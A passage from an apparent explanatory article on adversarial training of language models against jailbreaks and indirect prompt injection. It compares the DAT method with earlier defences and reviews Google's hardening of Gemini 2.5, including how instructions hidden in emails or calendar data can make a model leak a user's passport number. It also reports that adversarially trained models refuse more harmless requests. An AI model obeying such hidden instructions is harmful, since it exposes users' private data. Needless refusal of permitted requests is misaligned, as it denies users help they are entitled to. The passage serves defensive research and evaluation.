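|R(θ) − R_g(θ)| ≤ 2Mt

where R_g is the same risk computed with generated prompts. The proof is short. For a single response y, the difference between the two average losses is the sum, over all prompts, of the loss times the difference in probability. The loss is at most M in size, and the absolute differences in probability add up to twice the TV. Each response therefore contributes at most 2M · TV, and averaging over responses gives the bound.

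The bound's usefulness depends on t, which nobody can measure directly because the true distribution of natural prompts is unknown. Two values between −M and M differ by at most 2M, so at t = 0.5 the bound rules out only half of the possible error. Two distributions over whole prompts can easily be that far apart, since each may spread its probability over different wordings.

The training also departs from the theorem. A contains logarithms of probabilities, so it has no fixed limit M unless it is clipped, and Hu and colleagues removed the loss thresholds that an earlier method had used. They also trained on only part of the diffusion model's output. For each type of harmful request, they generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best against the target model, for a total of 1,600.

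At equal helpfulness, training on the 16 most effective prompts gave 78% robustness to generated prompts, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective. The theorem describes the generator's whole output, so it can't explain this difference, and the experiments are better evidence for the method than the bound is.

### Results and the cost to usefulness

Hu and colleagues tested two chat models on 100 harmful requests with five types of attack. An automated judge decided whether a response was harmful, and an attack succeeded if any of its attempts did. The last column counts requests for which at least one type of attack succeeded:

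| Model and training | Optimised text | Rewriting by another model | Random variations | Repeated asking | Generated prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
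| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 92% | 45% | 98% | 27% | 99% | 100% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 9% | 14% | 11% | 0% | 92% | 93% |
| MixAT | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 14% | 18% |

MixAT, an earlier method, trains on both attacked text and altered embeddings. The Llama results support the idea that coverage and search are separate problems. Continuous adversarial training alone fails against generated prompts, while a model trained only on generated prompts is still vulnerable to random variations. With either method, at least one attack succeeds on 88% of requests. DAT combines the two and reduces this to 36%.

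Using more generated prompts also helped. As the number per type of request rose from 1 to 16, the success rate of generated prompts against the Llama model fell from 54% to 22%.

But almost all of DAT's advantage comes from the one attack that resembles its own training. The test prompts for that attack come from the same diffusion method as DAT's training prompts, although the harmful requests come from a different dataset. The other methods did not see this attack in training. On the other four attack types, DAT does about as well as MixAT. The comparison leaves out the reworded and translated requests that motivated DAT. Testing those would show much more clearly whether DAT works on natural language in general or mainly on the output of one generator.

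The cost to ordinary usefulness depends on the measure. XSTest checks whether a model will answer harmless requests that superficially look unsafe. MMLU and the two ARC sets test knowledge and reasoning:

| Model and training | XSTest | MMLU | ARC, easy | ARC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, original | 66.0% | 63.8% | 81.5% | 53.0% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 46.4% | 63.7% | 81.0% | 52.0% |
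| MixAT | 45.6% | 61.2% | 82.7% | 51.3% |
| DAT | 46.4% | 63.9% | 81.3% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 74.8% | 78.9% | 86.2% | 61.9% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 54.4% | 78.7% | 85.6% | 60.7% |
| MixAT | 38.8% | 77.8% | 86.2% | 61.9% |
| DAT | 46.4% | 77.3% | 81.6% | 58.4% |

The Llama model kept its knowledge after DAT, while the Qwen model lost between 1.6 and 4.6 points on the three knowledge tests. Both became much more likely to refuse harmless requests, and their XSTest scores fell by about 20 and 28 points. Some of the apparent robustness in every adversarially trained model may therefore come from refusing more requests of all kinds.

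A developer can regain some helpfulness, at the expense of some resistance to attacks, by increasing λ or using fewer search steps. When Hu and colleagues tuned the Llama model to be nearly as helpful as the original, DAT was still about as resistant to generated prompts as earlier methods. But those prompts succeed against the earlier methods on at least three-quarters of requests.

### Old and new attacks on Gemini

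Google used adversarial training on a much larger system, its Gemini 2.5 model, to defend against a different kind of attack called indirect prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in data the model will read, such as an email, to make the model do something the user did not ask for. The model should ignore those instructions and carry out the user's request.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe the training in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. They created varied conversations in which the model uses tools, ran automated attacks to find hidden instructions that worked, and paired each instruction with a response that did what the user asked instead. They fine-tuned the model on these examples and also used reinforcement learning. They left some tools out of the training to test whether its effects carried over to them.

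They first tried 1,799 prompts with attacks made for the previous model, Gemini 2.0. These used five tools that were not in the training data. Attack success fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5, which looked like good transfer to new tools. Then they ran three automated attacks afresh against Gemini 2.5, with the aim of extracting a user's passport number:

| Tool and model | TAP | Actor–critic | Beam search |
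|---|---|---|---|
| Email (used in training), Gemini 2.0 | 99.8% | 66.2% | 74.8% |
| Email (used in training), Gemini 2.5 | 53.6% | 40.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar (not used in training), Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 96.8% | 98.6% |
| Calendar (not used in training), Gemini 2.5 | 94.6% | 59.6% | 0% |

The attacks' success rate fell by an average of 47 percentage points, but the strongest attack on the calendar tool worked almost as well as before. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had tested it only on the old attacks. The same was true of KataGo, which never lost to the original adversary but lost most of its games to a retrained one.

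The type of attack made a large difference. Beam search, which produces strings of random-looking tokens, nearly stopped working. TAP and actor–critic write natural language, which is harder to tell apart from legitimate instructions. The 0% for beam search could also mean that the search failed to find attacks that exist, as can happen with gradient masking in image classifiers. Shi and colleagues suspected something similar in tests of other defences, where old attacks sometimes worked better than ones adapted to the defence.

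These results don't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways. Shi and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability may even have made it easier to attack in natural language, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow hidden ones better. Comparing versions of Gemini 2.5 trained with and without the adversarial examples would show how much the adversarial training contributed.

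The same gap affects their findings on usefulness. They found no noticeable loss, and Gemini 2.5 matched other leading models of the time on a public leaderboard of user preferences. Its high rank shows that an adversarially trained model can still be very capable, but not how the same model would have ranked without that training.

Adding a warning to the prompt gave much more protection against TAP, the strongest attack. When Shi and colleagues told the model, after the retrieved data, not to reveal private information, TAP's success rate with the calendar tool fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had limited TAP to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection in this test came from the warning. The warning also has a drawback, because users sometimes want a model to share private information with someone they trust.
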